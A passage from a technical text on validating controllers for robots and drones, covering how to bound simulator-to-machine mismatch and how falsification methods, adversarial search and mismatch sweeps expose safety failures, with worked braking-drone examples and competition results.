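The same construction bounds the drone's mismatch. Suppose a tester measures a mismatch of 1.0 m/s² at a descent speed of 2 m/s, with an error of at most 0.1 m/s², and assumes that the mismatch grows by at most 0.5 m/s² for each extra 1 m/s of speed. At 2.8 m/s, the mismatch is then at most 1.0 + 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.5 m/s². Above that speed, the measurement no longer supports the bound used in the proof. If the rotors abruptly lose lift at 2.5 m/s, the mismatch grows faster than the tester assumed, and the calculated bound is wrong.

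Data can refute a value of L but can't confirm it. Two measurements of the mismatch are enough to reject L if they differ by more than L times the distance between the points where they were taken, after allowing for noise. Even if a hundred pairs of measurements pass this test, the mismatch could still change faster than L allows between the measured points.

Neural networks need extra structure before a bound like this applies to them. The usual verification tools certify the output of a trained network, whose weights are known, but a mismatch bound has to limit the difference between the network and an unknown physical function. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh, 2025) presents a network whose error bound grows with the distance to the nearest training data. The network's first block limits how far each layer can stretch its input,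 and its second block consists of splines, which are smooth piecewise polynomials with known error formulas. Without such limits, a network can map two distant states to the same internal features and assign high confidence to a state unlike anything in its training data.

Their bound is deterministic if the Lipschitz constants are correct. Violations of the error bound reached 8.2% with their previous design and fell to zero with the new one. In a simulation-style multi-agent control task, the average collision rate fell only from 1.8% to 1.1%, so a better error bound did not by itself make the controller safe.

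### Estimating the norm from data

Abdullah Tokmak and colleagues at Aalto University address the same problem differently. They object that the Lipschitz constant of an unknown function is about as hard to estimate as its RKHS norm. They keep the norm but estimate it during the trials.

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) starts from the norm of the Gaussian process mean. This norm approaches the true norm from below as data accumulate, and underestimating the true norm is dangerous. A small neural network, trained on artificial functions with known norms, therefore raises the estimate. The algorithm then generates thousands of random functions that fit the measurements and requires the estimate to exceed their average norm plus a statistical margin. In one example with a true norm of 1, this threshold was 5.71 after 5 samples, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. If the estimate falls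 short, the algorithm generates more random functions and eventually multiplies the estimate by a safety factor chosen by the user.

This works if the random functions have, on average, at least the norm of the real one. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that one can construct functions for which this is false. They also tested deliberately optimistic settings on a function with a norm of 2. SafeOpt, with its norm fixed at 0.4, ran an unsafe trial, and PACSBO did not. But under such settings the formal check can become ineffective, leaving only the neural network's prediction. On a real Furuta pendulum, which balances on a rotating arm, PACSBO ran 15 trials without a failure.

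*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor to PACSBO that has a proof of safety, which PACSBO lacked. The algorithm generates 1,000 random functions, sorts their norms, and can discard nearly 80 of the largest before using the next one as its bound. In a test on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, the bound was too low for two of them (1%), while the theory allowed 10%. With the paper's settings, the theorem guarantees safety with a probability of 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, at a confidence of 99%. SafeOpt guarantees safety with a probability of 99% when it is given a correct norm.

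The experiments are broader than PACSBO's. They include 30 trials on the real pendulum and six simulated benchmarks in which the experimenters changed the environment after training, for example by adding wind to a lunar lander. The new algorithm stayed safe in all of them. SafeOpt with a low norm often violated the threshold in the benchmarks, and with a high norm it mostly explored too little or stopped early.

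The proof now assumes that the real function's norm and the random functions' norms are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues concede that there is only one real function and that the assumption amounts to a prior belief about it. Their 200 test functions were also sums of kernel bumps, like the random functions used to set the limit, so the test could show little about what happens when the real function is generated differently.

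A tester can defend the slope limit L more easily than the norm. Data can't confirm either number, but L has physical units, so an engineer who knows the rotors can argue that 0.5 m/s² per 1 m/s is too low, while few people could judge whether a norm of 10 is too low. Estimating the norm is easiest to justify when nobody has a physical basis for L either.

### Conformal quantiles

Conformal prediction makes no assumption about smoothness. In the simplest version, the tester gives a score, such as the largest mismatch, to each of n calibration flights that were not used to fit the model. For a coverage of 1 − α, the bound is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

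Suppose nine calibration flights have these scores in m/s²:

0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6

For 80% coverage, the rank is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the bound is 1.3 m/s². For 90%, the rank is 9 and the bound is 1.6 m/s². For 95%, the rank would be 10, but the nine flights give only nine scores, so there is no finite bound.

If the tenth flight is of the same kind as the first nine, its score is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks, so it has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest. The required condition is called exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the flights is equally likely. The mismatch can have any shape and any distribution, and the model can be poor, although a poor model gives a large bound.

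The example uses one score per flight, since time steps within a flight are not exchangeable when a gust or a weak battery affects many steps in a row. Scoring each flight also makes the bound cover the whole next flight, whereas scoring each time step would cover only one step.

The conformal bound assumes that past and future flights are exchangeable, which data can't confirm. Past flights can show a trend, such as scores that rise as the propellers wear, but they can't rule out a future change. Even when the assumption holds, the 80% coverage is an average over all flights. If three quarters of flights are gentle and the bound covers 95% of them, it can cover as few as 35% of the rest and still reach 80% overall. A worst-case theorem assumes every flight stays within the bound, so a conformal bound supports only a probabilistic version of the theorem.

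*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) applies online conformal prediction to the problem that SafeOpt addresses. The algorithm adjusts how conservative it is after each trial and needs no norm or slope limit, but the user must accept a non-zero share of unsafe trials. A 10% share allows up to five unsafe trials in fifty. This is acceptable when an unsafe trial only means a poor score, but it makes the guarantee useless when an unsafe trial means a wrecked drone.

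### Measuring the sim-to-real gap

A tester can also measure the largest difference between simulator and machine without fitting a curve. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, define the sim-to-real gap as an upper bound on the one-step prediction error over all states and commands. Nobody can check every state, so they draw N random pairs of state and command, run each on the machine, and take the largest error. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, the error for a new random pair is at most this value with probability at least 1 − ε.

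They tried this on the Robotarium, a set of small wheeled robots at Georgia Tech, and on a four-legged robot. They modelled both as a unicycle, a point that drives forwards and turns. For each sample, they sent the robot to a random position and gave it a random command. On the Robotarium, 600 samples gave a gap of 0.198, which should cover 99.5% of new samples with 95% confidence. They collected 2,400 samples in all, and the true 99.5% cutoff was below 0.198. For the four-legged robot, they took 100 samples, enough to claim 97% coverage, and did not check the cutoff.

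A bound can have excellent coverage and still be too loose for a useful controller. A gap of 0.198 is large for this model because, at the printed speed limits and time step, the unicycle's state can change by at most about 0.104 in one step. The allowed error is therefore nearly twice the largest predicted movement. The norm mixes metres with radians, and turning accounts for most of the 0.104.

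Akella and colleagues next added to the simulator a random disturbance no larger than the measured gap. They looked for controllers that avoided obstacles in at least 99% of random scenarios, with 95% confidence. The chosen controllers succeeded in all 40 further hardware tests on the Robotarium and all 10 on the four-legged robot, which is good evidence for the method under the conditions tested.

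This result isn't evidence for a worst-case guarantee, for two reasons. First, the 99.5% applies to one step, and a run could last 200 steps. If exceedances were independent, the chance of staying within the gap for a whole 200-step run would be only 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37%. Second, the simulated disturbance was random at each step, so pushes in different directions largely cancelled out. For the braking drone, if a random mismatch between −1.5 and 1.5 m/s² is redrawn 50 times a second, its average over a half-second stop has a standard deviation of 0.17 m/s², so a steady push of 1.5 m/s² would almost never occur.

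Data can't confirm the assumption that the machine in operation will encounter states and commands with the same frequencies as in the random sampling. This assumption may not hold because a controller steering towards a goal doesn't choose its commands at random.

### Testing coverage

The tester can check a bound from any method by counting how often it holds on flights that weren't used to make it. The held-out set needs to consist of whole flights. If the tester splits a flight's time steps at random, nearly every held-out step has a neighbour 20 milliseconds away in the training data, and almost any method will look good.

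Coverage depends on the true error, but the measured residual also contains sensor noise. When a residual differs from the bound by less than the noise limit, the tester cannot tell whether the bound covers the true error without measuring again with a better instrument. Fiedler and colleagues avoided this problem by using artificial functions whose true values they knew.

The tester should report both the share of time steps in which the mismatch stayed within the bound and the share of flights in which it did so throughout. A proof about whole flights depends on the second. The tester should also break both shares down by speed, command and battery state, because the overall figures can hide conditions under which the bound nearly always fails.

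Held-out flights from the same test days share the calibration flights' weather, payload and pilot habits, so the tester needs flights that deliberately differ in ways the mission might. For the earlier drone, which loses 0.5 m/s² of braking for each 1 m/s of descent speed, suppose the calibration flights have top speeds spread evenly between 0 and 2 m/s. With plenty of flights, a 90% conformal bound is about 0.9 m/s², and about 90% of held-out flights fall within it. On flights with top speeds between 2 and 3 m/s, the mismatch reaches 1.0 to 1.5 m/s², so the bound covers none of them.

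The meaning of such a drop depends on the method. Conformal and sim-to-real guarantees don't cover faster flights, so the drop only measures how well the bounds hold beyond their guarantees. A Gaussian process band is meant to hold there too, because it widens away from the data. If the mismatch leaves the band at a state where σ is still small, the length scale is probably too long, and if it leaves the band where σ is large, β is too low. For a Lipschitz bound, the tester compares each new residual with the nearest old ones. If the slope between them exceeds L after the noise allowance, L and every bound computed from it must be raised.

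### Why a new policy can break an old bound

The policy determines which states the drone visits and which commands it gets there, so residuals collected under one policy cover only those states and commands. A cautious policy's logs contain no fast descents, so if an updated policy descends faster, the residuals can exceed the old bound, even on the same drone in the same air.

Learning can make this worse. Training a policy on the model selects for behaviour that scores well in the model, and fast descents score too well because the model omits the loss of braking. Training therefore tends to push the drone towards states where the model overestimates the drone's performance.

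A statistical bound may hold less often after the policy changes, and how much less often is easy to calculate in simple cases. Suppose 0.5% of state-command pairs under the old policy exceed the bound, and the new policy visits no group of pairs more than ten times as often as the old one did. Then at most 5% of pairs exceed it under the new policy. If the new policy visits pairs that the old one never did, there is no such limit. Gaussian process and Lipschitz bounds still hold after the policy changes as long as their smoothness assumptions are true, but they become wide in the newly visited region, perhaps too wide for the drone to fly there.

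Safety filters raise the same problem even when nobody retrains the policy. The drone's filter commands full thrust near the edge of the safe set, which may happen in 1% of time steps in ordinary flying. A bound with 99% coverage can be wrong at all of those steps, which are the ones the guarantee depends on. Tests of the bound should deliberately trigger the filter many times, starting from a safe height above a virtual floor.

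Measuring the residuals again with the final policy and filter gives a new bound, which changes the filter. The changed filter leads to different flights, which produce different residuals. An engineer can stop this cycle by setting the bound with some margin, freezing the policy and the filter, and then checking on new flights that the mismatch stays within the bound.

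## Searching for the disturbance that breaks the controller

Suppose a programmer enters the drone's mismatch bound as 1.0 instead of 1.5 m/s². For a descent at 2 m/s, the code then puts the edge of the safe set at 2²/(2 × 3) = 0.67 m rather than the correct 0.80 m. The theorem is still right and the flight data still support a bound of 1.5 m/s², so neither reviewing the proof nor checking the bound against the flight data will catch the mistake.

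A tester starts a simulated drone at the computed edge and draws a new mismatch between −1.5 and 1.5 m/s² fifty times a second. The draws nearly cancel, so the drone stops in about 0.50 m, with a standard deviation of 2.5 cm, and a million such runs would almost certainly all pass. But the guarantee also covers a constant downward push of 1.5 m/s². Under that push, the drone needs 0.80 m to stop but has only 0.67 m, so it hits the ground at 0.82 m/s.

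For most machines, nobody can identify the worst disturbance in advance, so an algorithm has to search for it. This is called falsification, an automated search for an initial state or disturbance that makes the system violate its specification.

### The margin to minimise

A search needs more than pass-or-fail results, because passes alone don't show which disturbance to try next. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats falsification as minimising a cost that measures how safe a run was. For the drone, the cost can be its lowest height above the floor. From the faulty edge, this margin is 17 cm with no push and 10 cm with a constant push of 0.5 m/s². Both runs pass, but the push reduces the margin, so the search should try stronger pushes. At 1.5 m/s² the margin is −13 cm, provided the simulator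 lets the drone continue below the floor.

Signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on signals over time, extends this idea to complicated requirements. Its building block is an inequality μ > 0, and the margin of that inequality at any moment is μ itself. The margin ρ of a longer formula follows from these rules:

| Formula | Margin |
|---|---|
| not A | −ρ(A) |
| A and B | the smaller of ρ(A) and ρ(B) |
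| A or B | the larger of ρ(A) and ρ(B) |
| always A | the smallest ρ(A) over the time interval |
| eventually A | the largest ρ(A) over the time interval |

The literature calls ρ the robustness of the run. A negative value means that the run violated the formula. With S for the safe set and W for the mismatch bound, the test becomes:

*Minimise ρ over all starts x(0) in S and all mismatch signals d(t) that stay in W.*

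The search has to enforce W at every time step, because a crash under a stronger push doesn't count against the guarantee.

Robustness is less useful as a guide when a formula mixes units. Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*, use the example of a quadcopter that must stay below 3 m whenever its battery is under 30%. "If A, then B" means "not A, or B", so the margin is the larger of b − 0.3 and 3 − h, where b is the battery level and h the height in metres. At a battery level of 25% and a height of 3.1 m, the margin is −0.05. At 10 m it is still −0.05, because the battery term is still the larger one. The same thing can happen before a violation, leaving the search without guidance from the variable that matters. Rescaling the variables helps, but as Corso and colleagues point out, the tester may not know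 the variables' ranges in advance.

A mismatch signal can take a different value at every instant, but a search algorithm can only adjust a finite list of numbers, so testers usually hold the signal constant over each of a few intervals. For the drone, the search adjusts six numbers: the signal's value in each of four 0.2-second intervals, the starting height and the starting speed. It can't find failures that require the signal to change more often than every 0.2 seconds.

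The choice of input shape can matter more than the search algorithm. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of an annual competition between falsification tools, which search for inputs, such as throttle and brake signals, that make a system violate a stated requirement. One requirement forbids an automatic gearbox from leaving first gear within 2.5 seconds of entering it. When participants could choose the shape of the input, uniform random search, with up to 1,500 simulations per trial, found a violation in one trial out of ten. When the rules required a piecewise constant input, it found one in all ten trials, after 21 simulations on average.

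### The worst disturbance from a value function

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the worst-case mismatch at each state, so a tester who has the value function can use it as an adversary. At each time step, the tester reads the simulated state, finds the mismatch in W that lowers the value fastest, and applies it until the next step. Extra descent speed lowers the drone's value, so the tester always applies the full 1.5 m/s² downwards, and one run exposes the coding error.

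The tester has to compute this value function independently. If the tester reuses the designers' file, the opponent is also limited to 1.0 m/s². The drone then needs exactly the 0.67 m it has, and the test passes.

Yang and Ozay (2021) describe the version for discrete time steps in *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections*. The computation starts with the set of unsafe states and adds every state from which, whatever command the controller picks, some disturbance leads into the set. Repeating this step produces the set D, from which an adversary can force the system into an unsafe state under any controller. At 0.67 m and 2 m/s the drone is in D, so no controller could keep it safe against the worst push.

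The calculation of D doesn't use the controller under test, so it stays manageable even when the controller is a large neural network. But the resulting disturbance is the worst one against a perfect controller. A learned policy can have other weaknesses, such as dithering between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, and this disturbance may never trigger them. The method also needs a model with few state variables, because it computes reachability on a grid.

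### Gradients through the simulator

If every step of the simulator and the controller is differentiable, the tester can use backpropagation to compute how the margin responds to the push at each moment. The tester starts with any signal, simulates it, and works backwards through the run to get the derivatives. They then change each push slightly in the direction that lowers the margin, cut it back to the limits of W if it exceeds them, and repeat.

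With no push, the drone takes 0.5 seconds to stop, or 25 steps of 20 milliseconds. A push of 1 m/s² during the first step lowers its lowest point by about 1 cm, because the extra speed lasts for the rest of the stop. The same push in the last step has almost no effect. The derivatives of the lowest point with respect to the push at each step all have the same sign, so the search moves towards a constant push of 1.5 m/s². One backward pass gives all 25 derivatives, while measuring them by trial would take 25 extra simulations.

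A derivative only describes the effect of very small changes, so it doesn't show whether a slightly different state would have triggered the safety filter. The smallest height over time also occurs at a single moment, so its gradient carries no information about other near misses in the run. Smooth approximations of the margin, which Corso and colleagues list, reduce this problem. The search can still settle on a signal that is only the worst among similar signals, so testers restart it from many random signals. Testers also can't compute gradients through a controller they receive only as a compiled program.

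### Search by simulation alone

Black-box methods need only a simulator that returns a margin for each mismatch signal. In the cross-entropy method, the tester draws perhaps 100 signals from a broad distribution, simulates them and keeps the ten with the lowest margins. The tester then fits a new distribution to these ten and draws the next 100 from it. For the drone, the ten kept from the first batch will mostly push downwards early in the stop, so the next batch pushes downwards more, and after several rounds nearly all signals are close to the limit. The method can fail if the distribution narrows around the first group of bad signals before the tester has sampled a worse group elsewhere.

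Evolutionary algorithms also keep the worst signals and vary them. CMA-ES, a common one, learns which numbers should change together, which matters if a failure needs both a strong push and a low start.

Bayesian optimization suits slow simulators because it uses all earlier results to choose the next run. It fits a Gaussian process to the margins found so far, which gives a predicted margin m(w) and a standard deviation σ(w) for each candidate disturbance w. The next simulation uses the candidate with the lowest m(w) − √β × σ(w), which favors disturbances with a low predicted margin or high uncertainty. The tester then adds the result and refits the process.

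Gaussian processes with the usual kernels assume a smooth function, but "and" and "or" create kinks in the margin. Ghosh and colleagues therefore fit a separate process to each inequality and combine the predictions with the minimum and maximum rules. They write that earlier work ignored this structure and so converged slowly or could miss counterexamples. They can also conclude that no counterexample exists if the lower bound on the margin is positive for every candidate. That conclusion depends on β and the kernel, so it has the same weakness that Fiedler and colleagues found in safe Bayesian optimization.

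### Training an adversary to find likely failures

A search that only minimises the margin may return a failure that will never happen in practice. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most likely failure, using an adversary trained by reinforcement learning. The adversary observes the simulated state, picks the next disturbance, and is rewarded both for causing a violation and for using disturbances that are likely under a probability model. In one form of the objective given by Corso, Moss and colleagues, the quantity to be minimised is the margin for a safe run and minus the probability for a failed run, so the search first finds a failure and then looks for more probable ones.

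Suppose the pushes on the drone are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², drawn independently fifty times a second. The most likely crash from the faulty edge then comes from a push that starts near 1.5 m/s² and fades steadily to zero as the drone comes to rest, because earlier pushes move the drone further. In this model, that push is about a hundred million times as likely as the constant push of 1.0 m/s² that would also use up the whole 0.67 m, though both are extremely rare. The comparison depends entirely on the assumption of independent draws. If real gusts last for half a second, the constant push is no longer so unlikely.

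An unlikely violation still refutes a worst-case guarantee, but the likelihood helps designers decide what to repair first.

Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, object that adaptive stress testing does not necessarily explore the range of possible failures. They work backwards from collisions. The probability of failure from a state s is

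*v(s) = sum over disturbances x of p(x | s) × v(s′)*

where p(x | s) is the probability of the disturbance and s′ is the state it leads to. Collisions have v = 1, and runs that ended safely have v = 0. The simulator then draws each disturbance with probability p(x | s) × v(s′)/v(s), which produces failures in their natural proportions. Suppose one disturbance has a probability of 0.001 and leads to a state with v = 0.5, while an undisturbed step has a probability of 0.976 and leads to v = 0.0001. The simulator will choose the rare disturbance about five times as often as the undisturbed step.

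The test case is a car that turns left across traffic while other cars may speed up, slow down, or switch their turn signals on or off. In each 0.18-second step, a sudden strong acceleration has a 1 in 1,000 probability. Of the methods compared in the two-car case, ordinary random simulation with the true probabilities found the fewest failures.

The obstacle is again the number of states. Each car has 900, so two cars have 810,000 and five have about 6 × 10¹⁴. The method solves the problem for pairs of cars and trains a neural network to combine the answers, so the result is approximate when three cars interact. Turning such results into an overall failure probability is more a statistical problem than a search problem.

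### Using a known model of the machine

Many machines have simple equations of motion but a controller that nobody can analyse, and Yang and Ozay's algorithm exploits this combination. The adversary chooses both the disturbance and the sensor noise, which alters the measurements the controller receives.

The algorithm starts from a set of states that are already lost, such as D. It then looks for a sensor reading y where, for every possible command, some true state consistent with y and some disturbance lead into the lost set. It queries the real controller for its command at y only after finding such a reading. Using that command, it computes all the states from which the adversary can force the machine into the lost set, and these become the target for the next step backwards. When the set includes an allowed starting state, the algorithm runs forwards and records the disturbances and sensor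 errors. It queries the controller at only a few readings per step, so a complicated controller adds little computation.

In one example, two identical cars approach a crossing, and each uses MPC to decide which goes first. Each car measures its own position to within 0.25 m and the other's to within 1 m. Dozens of random simulations produced no collision. The algorithm found a collision in which the cars have the same position and speed, but the sensor errors make each car's controller calculate that it has priority, so both accelerate.

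They also generated 18 random obstacle-avoidance problems with 2, 6 or 10 state variables. In 11 of them, the algorithm found a violation that began inside the allowed starting set. In the other seven, the violations it found began outside that set. For comparison, they ran ten random simulations per problem from the same starting state as the violation found. These produced a failure in only three of the 18 problems. The search also took less time than the ten simulations in every problem, because simulating the MPC controller is slow. Ten runs are a very weak baseline, though, since a tester would normally try thousands.

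The algorithm did even better against S-TaLiRo, an established black-box tool, which found a violation in one of eight cases after running for hours. Yang and Ozay themselves call the comparison unfair, because S-TaLiRo doesn't get the equations of motion. It also ran only 50 to 100 simulations for the slow MPC controllers.

Because the method relies on a simple model, it can find violations that don't occur in the detailed model. Yang and Ozay divide the difference between the two models into a part p, which is known once the state and command are fixed, and a part q, which is only known to stay within a set. For the cars, p is the air drag that grows with the square of speed. The adversary may adapt its disturbance to p, but the disturbance has to cause a violation for every q in the set. Any violation found this way also occurs in the detailed model, as long as p and q cover the whole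 difference.

The method works only for controllers without memory, so it can't test one that averages its sensor readings over time. It can also miss violations, so finding none doesn't prove the controller is safe.

### How much better than random search?

In the 2026 competition, most participants ran ten trials per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per trial. Excluding five artificial models, there were 24 requirements with piecewise constant inputs. Uniform random search succeeded in all ten trials on 15 of these requirements and failed in all ten on five. Many published benchmarks are therefore so easy that solving them doesn't show that a search method is strong.

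The table shows how many of ten trials succeeded for each of four requirements on the same car model, with the mean number of simulations in those successful trials in brackets. ARIsTEO fits a fast approximate model to the simulator and searches that model first. ATheNA adds an engineer's hints to the margin. CRLFal trains an adversary by reinforcement learning, with a limit of 100 simulations, and GLLMPro uses OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to propose inputs.

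| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 (31) | 10 (1) |
| Engine stays below 4,750 rpm for 10 s | 10 (19) | 10 (22) | 10 (83) | 10 (21) | 10 (1) |
| No early exit from fourth gear | 10 (48) | 10 (31) | 10 (119) | 10 (23) | 10 (161) |
| If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 s, speed stays below 50 for the first 8 s | 10 (472) | 4 (982) | 9 (294) | 10 (53) | 9 (317) |

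Like the drone's coding error, a violation of the first requirement is hard to find with random inputs. The car exceeds a speed of 120 only if the driver holds the throttle down and leaves the brake alone, and the random inputs kept changing both. Each 20-second input has four throttle settings and four brake settings. If each setting had to fall in the right quarter of its range, only about one random input in 65,000 would cause a violation. The ten random trials ran 15,000 simulations and found no violations.

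ATheNA's hint for this requirement, to keep the throttle high and the brake low, was correct, but its optimizer still found no violation in any of the ten trials. GLLMPro found one with its first simulation every time. GPT-5 may have inferred that full throttle makes a car go fast, but its prompts also kept the signal names of a public benchmark from about 2015, so the problem may have been in its training data. On the fourth-gear requirement, GLLMPro needed more simulations than random search.

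Khandait and colleagues do not name a winner. Participants used different computers, some tuned their tools for each requirement, and ATheNA's hints came from reverse-engineering the models. The results still show that a sophisticated search can do worse than a random one. With freely shaped inputs, ARIsTEO found no violation of the last requirement in the table, while random search found one in all ten trials.

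### Why extreme values aren't enough

The strongest push is the worst one for the braking drone, and testers often assume the same is true of other machines. They try the heaviest and lightest loads, or the strongest wind from either side, and take those tests to cover everything in between.

Suppose the drone with the coding error also has a wind alarm, which makes it brake 0.20 m earlier when the push exceeds 1.3 m/s². The drone passes at both extremes. With no push, it needs 0.50 m to stop and has 0.67 m, and with the full push of 1.5 m/s², it needs 0.80 m and has 0.87 m. It fails at a push of 1.2 m/s², because the alarm doesn't trigger and the drone needs 0.71 m but has only 0.67 m.

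The last requirement in the table has the same structure. At full throttle the engine exceeds 3,000 rpm, so the requirement no longer applies, and with no throttle the car never reaches a speed of 50. ATheNA's engineers aimed for an average throttle of about 45%. Another tool, FalCAuN, tried only throttle settings of 0, 50 and 100%, which is a likely reason it found no violation of this requirement in the trials with freely shaped inputs. It did find violations of closely related requirements.

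For a linear machine with a linear controller, testing only extreme values is enough, because some worst-case signal is at one limit or the other at every moment. The tester still has to find the right sequence. Over 25 time steps there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, patterns of up and down, and only two of them are constant pushes. In one of Yang and Ozay's examples, a linear machine has a controller that is linear up to a limit on its command. Producing a violation took 115 steps and required the disturbance and the sensor noise to follow a special periodic pattern. S-TaLiRo had not found a violation after 100,000 iterations.

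### Testing the adversary

A search may find no violation because the controller is safe or because the search is too weak. In the 2026 competition, no tool found a violation for a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network, and either explanation could be true. To use such a result as evidence of safety, a tester has to show that the search would probably have found a violation if one existed.

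The most direct way to test the search is to plant a known fault and see whether the search finds it. The coding error is a good candidate because random pushes miss it. A tester who had tried it on random search would have known not to trust the million passes. The tester can use smaller faults to measure the adversary's sensitivity. If the edge is moved to 0.79 m, only constant pushes above about 1.47 m/s² cause a crash, so the search has to come within 2% of the worst case. The planted faults should also differ in kind, because an adversary that is good at finding steady pushes may miss a fault that appears only when the push reverses. Ideally, someone other than the person tuning the search should plant the faults.

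The tester should also vary the budget and record the lowest margin found with each one. If the margin is still falling at the largest budget, the search stopped too early. On the last requirement in the table, random search needed an average of 472 simulations to find a violation. If every simulation had the same chance of finding one, a search limited to 100 simulations would have missed it about four times in five.

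The lowest margin found in a search can appear to level off well above the true minimum. For the drone with random pushes, it is typically about 10 cm after 100 runs, 8 cm after 1,000 and 6 cm after 10,000. A tester could easily conclude that the margin is converging to a safe value, but the true minimum is −13 cm.

The tester should compare several adversaries that work in different ways, such as a value function, a black-box optimizer and a trained adversary, with random search as the baseline. All of them should get the same disturbance bound, starting set and number of simulations, and each needs several trials because most of them involve chance. If one adversary finds a margin of −13 cm and another stops at 6 cm, the second was too weak on this problem. Agreement between adversaries is reassuring only if their assumptions differ. For example, three optimizers that hold the push constant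 for 0.2 seconds at a time will all miss a failure that needs faster changes.

Testers should replay every reported failure in independent software, because a search for low margins tends to end up where the simulator's errors make the margin look lowest. For example, a crude simulator might assume that the drone keeps its old speed throughout each 20-millisecond step, and so compute a stopping distance of 0.82 m under the worst push instead of the correct 0.80 m. The search would then report a 2 cm violation even though the drone's safe set is correct.

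The competition has replayed reported failures since 2021. Its checker tests whether the input stayed within its allowed range, whether the run violated the requirement, and whether the reported margin agrees with that result. It did not confirm some of FalCAuN's failures because FalCAuN samples signals only at discrete times and can miss what happens in between. It also rejected some of ARIsTEO's inputs because the throttle angle was exactly 61.2 degrees and had to be below that. The original values were slightly lower, but the file format rounded them up. A mismatch of 1.4999 m/s² saved as 1.50 would cause the same problem if the mismatch had to stay below 1.5 m/s², so the tester should store the signal at full precision, along with the starting state, the random seed and the software version.

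## Testing beyond the assumed mismatch

The searches described so far stay inside the mismatch bound because the guarantee doesn't apply outside it. But the bound may be too low, and no amount of flight data can rule that out. A tester should also search past the bound to find the smallest mismatch that produces a violation (the breaking point) and to see how severe the violations are. Two drones can have the same proof for mismatches up to 1.5 m/s², yet at 1.6 m/s² one may dip 3 cm too low while the other flips over. The tester should list violations outside the bound separately, since they don't refute the guarantee.

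### Sweeping the mismatch

Suppose the braking drone is descending at 2 m/s and gets full thrust at 1.0 m, which is 20 cm above the edge of its safe set. With a mismatch of d it brakes at 4 − d, so it stops in time as long as d is no higher than

*4 − 2²/(2 × 1.0) = 2.0 m/s²*

Most machines have no such formula, so the tester has to find the breaking point with a sweep. The tester fixes the starting state, raises the size of the mismatch in steps from zero to well past the bound, and at each size searches for the most harmful disturbance with the methods already described. The second column below shows the drone's lowest points in the sweep, measured relative to the virtual floor, which is 1 m above the real one.

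| Mismatch (m/s²) | Lowest point | Speed at the floor | Lowest point with a 0.1 s delay | Speed at the floor with the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 m | – | +0.30 m | – |
| 1.0 | +0.33 m | – | +0.13 m | – |
| 1.5 (the bound) | +0.20 m | – | 0.00 m | 0 m/s |
| 2.0 | 0.00 m | 0 m/s | −0.20 m | 0.89 m/s |
| 2.5 | −0.33 m | 1.00 m/s | −0.53 m | 1.26 m/s |
| 3.0 | −1.00 m | 1.41 m/s | −1.20 m | 1.55 m/s |

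The tester needs results close to the breaking point, because extrapolating from small mismatches can be badly wrong. As the mismatch grows from 0 to 1.0 m/s², the drone's lowest point drops by 17 cm. A straight line through these two results reaches the floor at 3.0 m/s², but the drone reaches it at 2.0 m/s².

It helps to plot both the share of runs with a violation and the worst margin against the size of the mismatch. If the starting height varies evenly between 0.8 and 1.2 m, the share rises from zero at 1.5 m/s² to 100% at about 2.3 m/s² and stays there, while the worst margin keeps falling. The worst margin also shrinks before the first violation, so it can serve as an early warning.

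A tester can save runs by bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval between a passing mismatch and a failing one. This works only if every mismatch above the breaking point also fails. The earlier drone with the wind alarm failed at 1.2 m/s² but passed at 1.5, so bisection between 0 and 1.5 would never have started, because the drone passes at both ends.

### Adding a delay that the bound never included

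Suppose that full thrust arrives 0.1 seconds after the command and the drone keeps descending at 2 m/s until then. It descends 0.2 m before it starts to brake, so the breaking point falls from 2.0 to 1.5 m/s². With a delay of 0.15 seconds, the breaking point falls to 1.14 m/s², and the drone violates its constraint under a mismatch that the proof supposedly covers. The designers had bounded an extra acceleration but had not considered a delay.

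Sweeping mismatch and delay separately would miss failures caused by their combination. The drone passes with a mismatch of 1.9 m/s² and no delay, and with a delay of 0.24 seconds and no mismatch. But when a smaller mismatch of 1.2 m/s² is combined with a shorter delay of 0.15 seconds, it dips 1.4 cm below the floor.

Testing every combination of ten values for each of six quantities would take a million runs, so in practice a tester sweeps the pairs that an engineer expects to interact and searches the rest for the smallest combined mismatch that causes a violation. Comparing the sizes of these mismatches requires a common scale for accelerations and delays. Dividing each quantity by its assumed limit works for the acceleration but not for the delay, whose assumed limit is zero. The tester has to choose a plausible delay as the unit and state the choice, because the breaking point depends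 on it.

### Input-to-state safety

Some controllers have a proven limit on how far the state can leave the safe set when the mismatch is larger than expected. The name for this property is input-to-state safety, which Kolathaya and Ames (2018) defined for barrier functions in *Input-to-State Safety with Control Barrier Functions*. If h is non-negative on the safe set, then under disturbances of size up to d the state must stay in the larger set

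*h ≥ −γ(d)*

where γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. A small disturbance can therefore cause only a small violation. The larger set that Alan and colleagues compute for an underestimated bound is a result of this kind.

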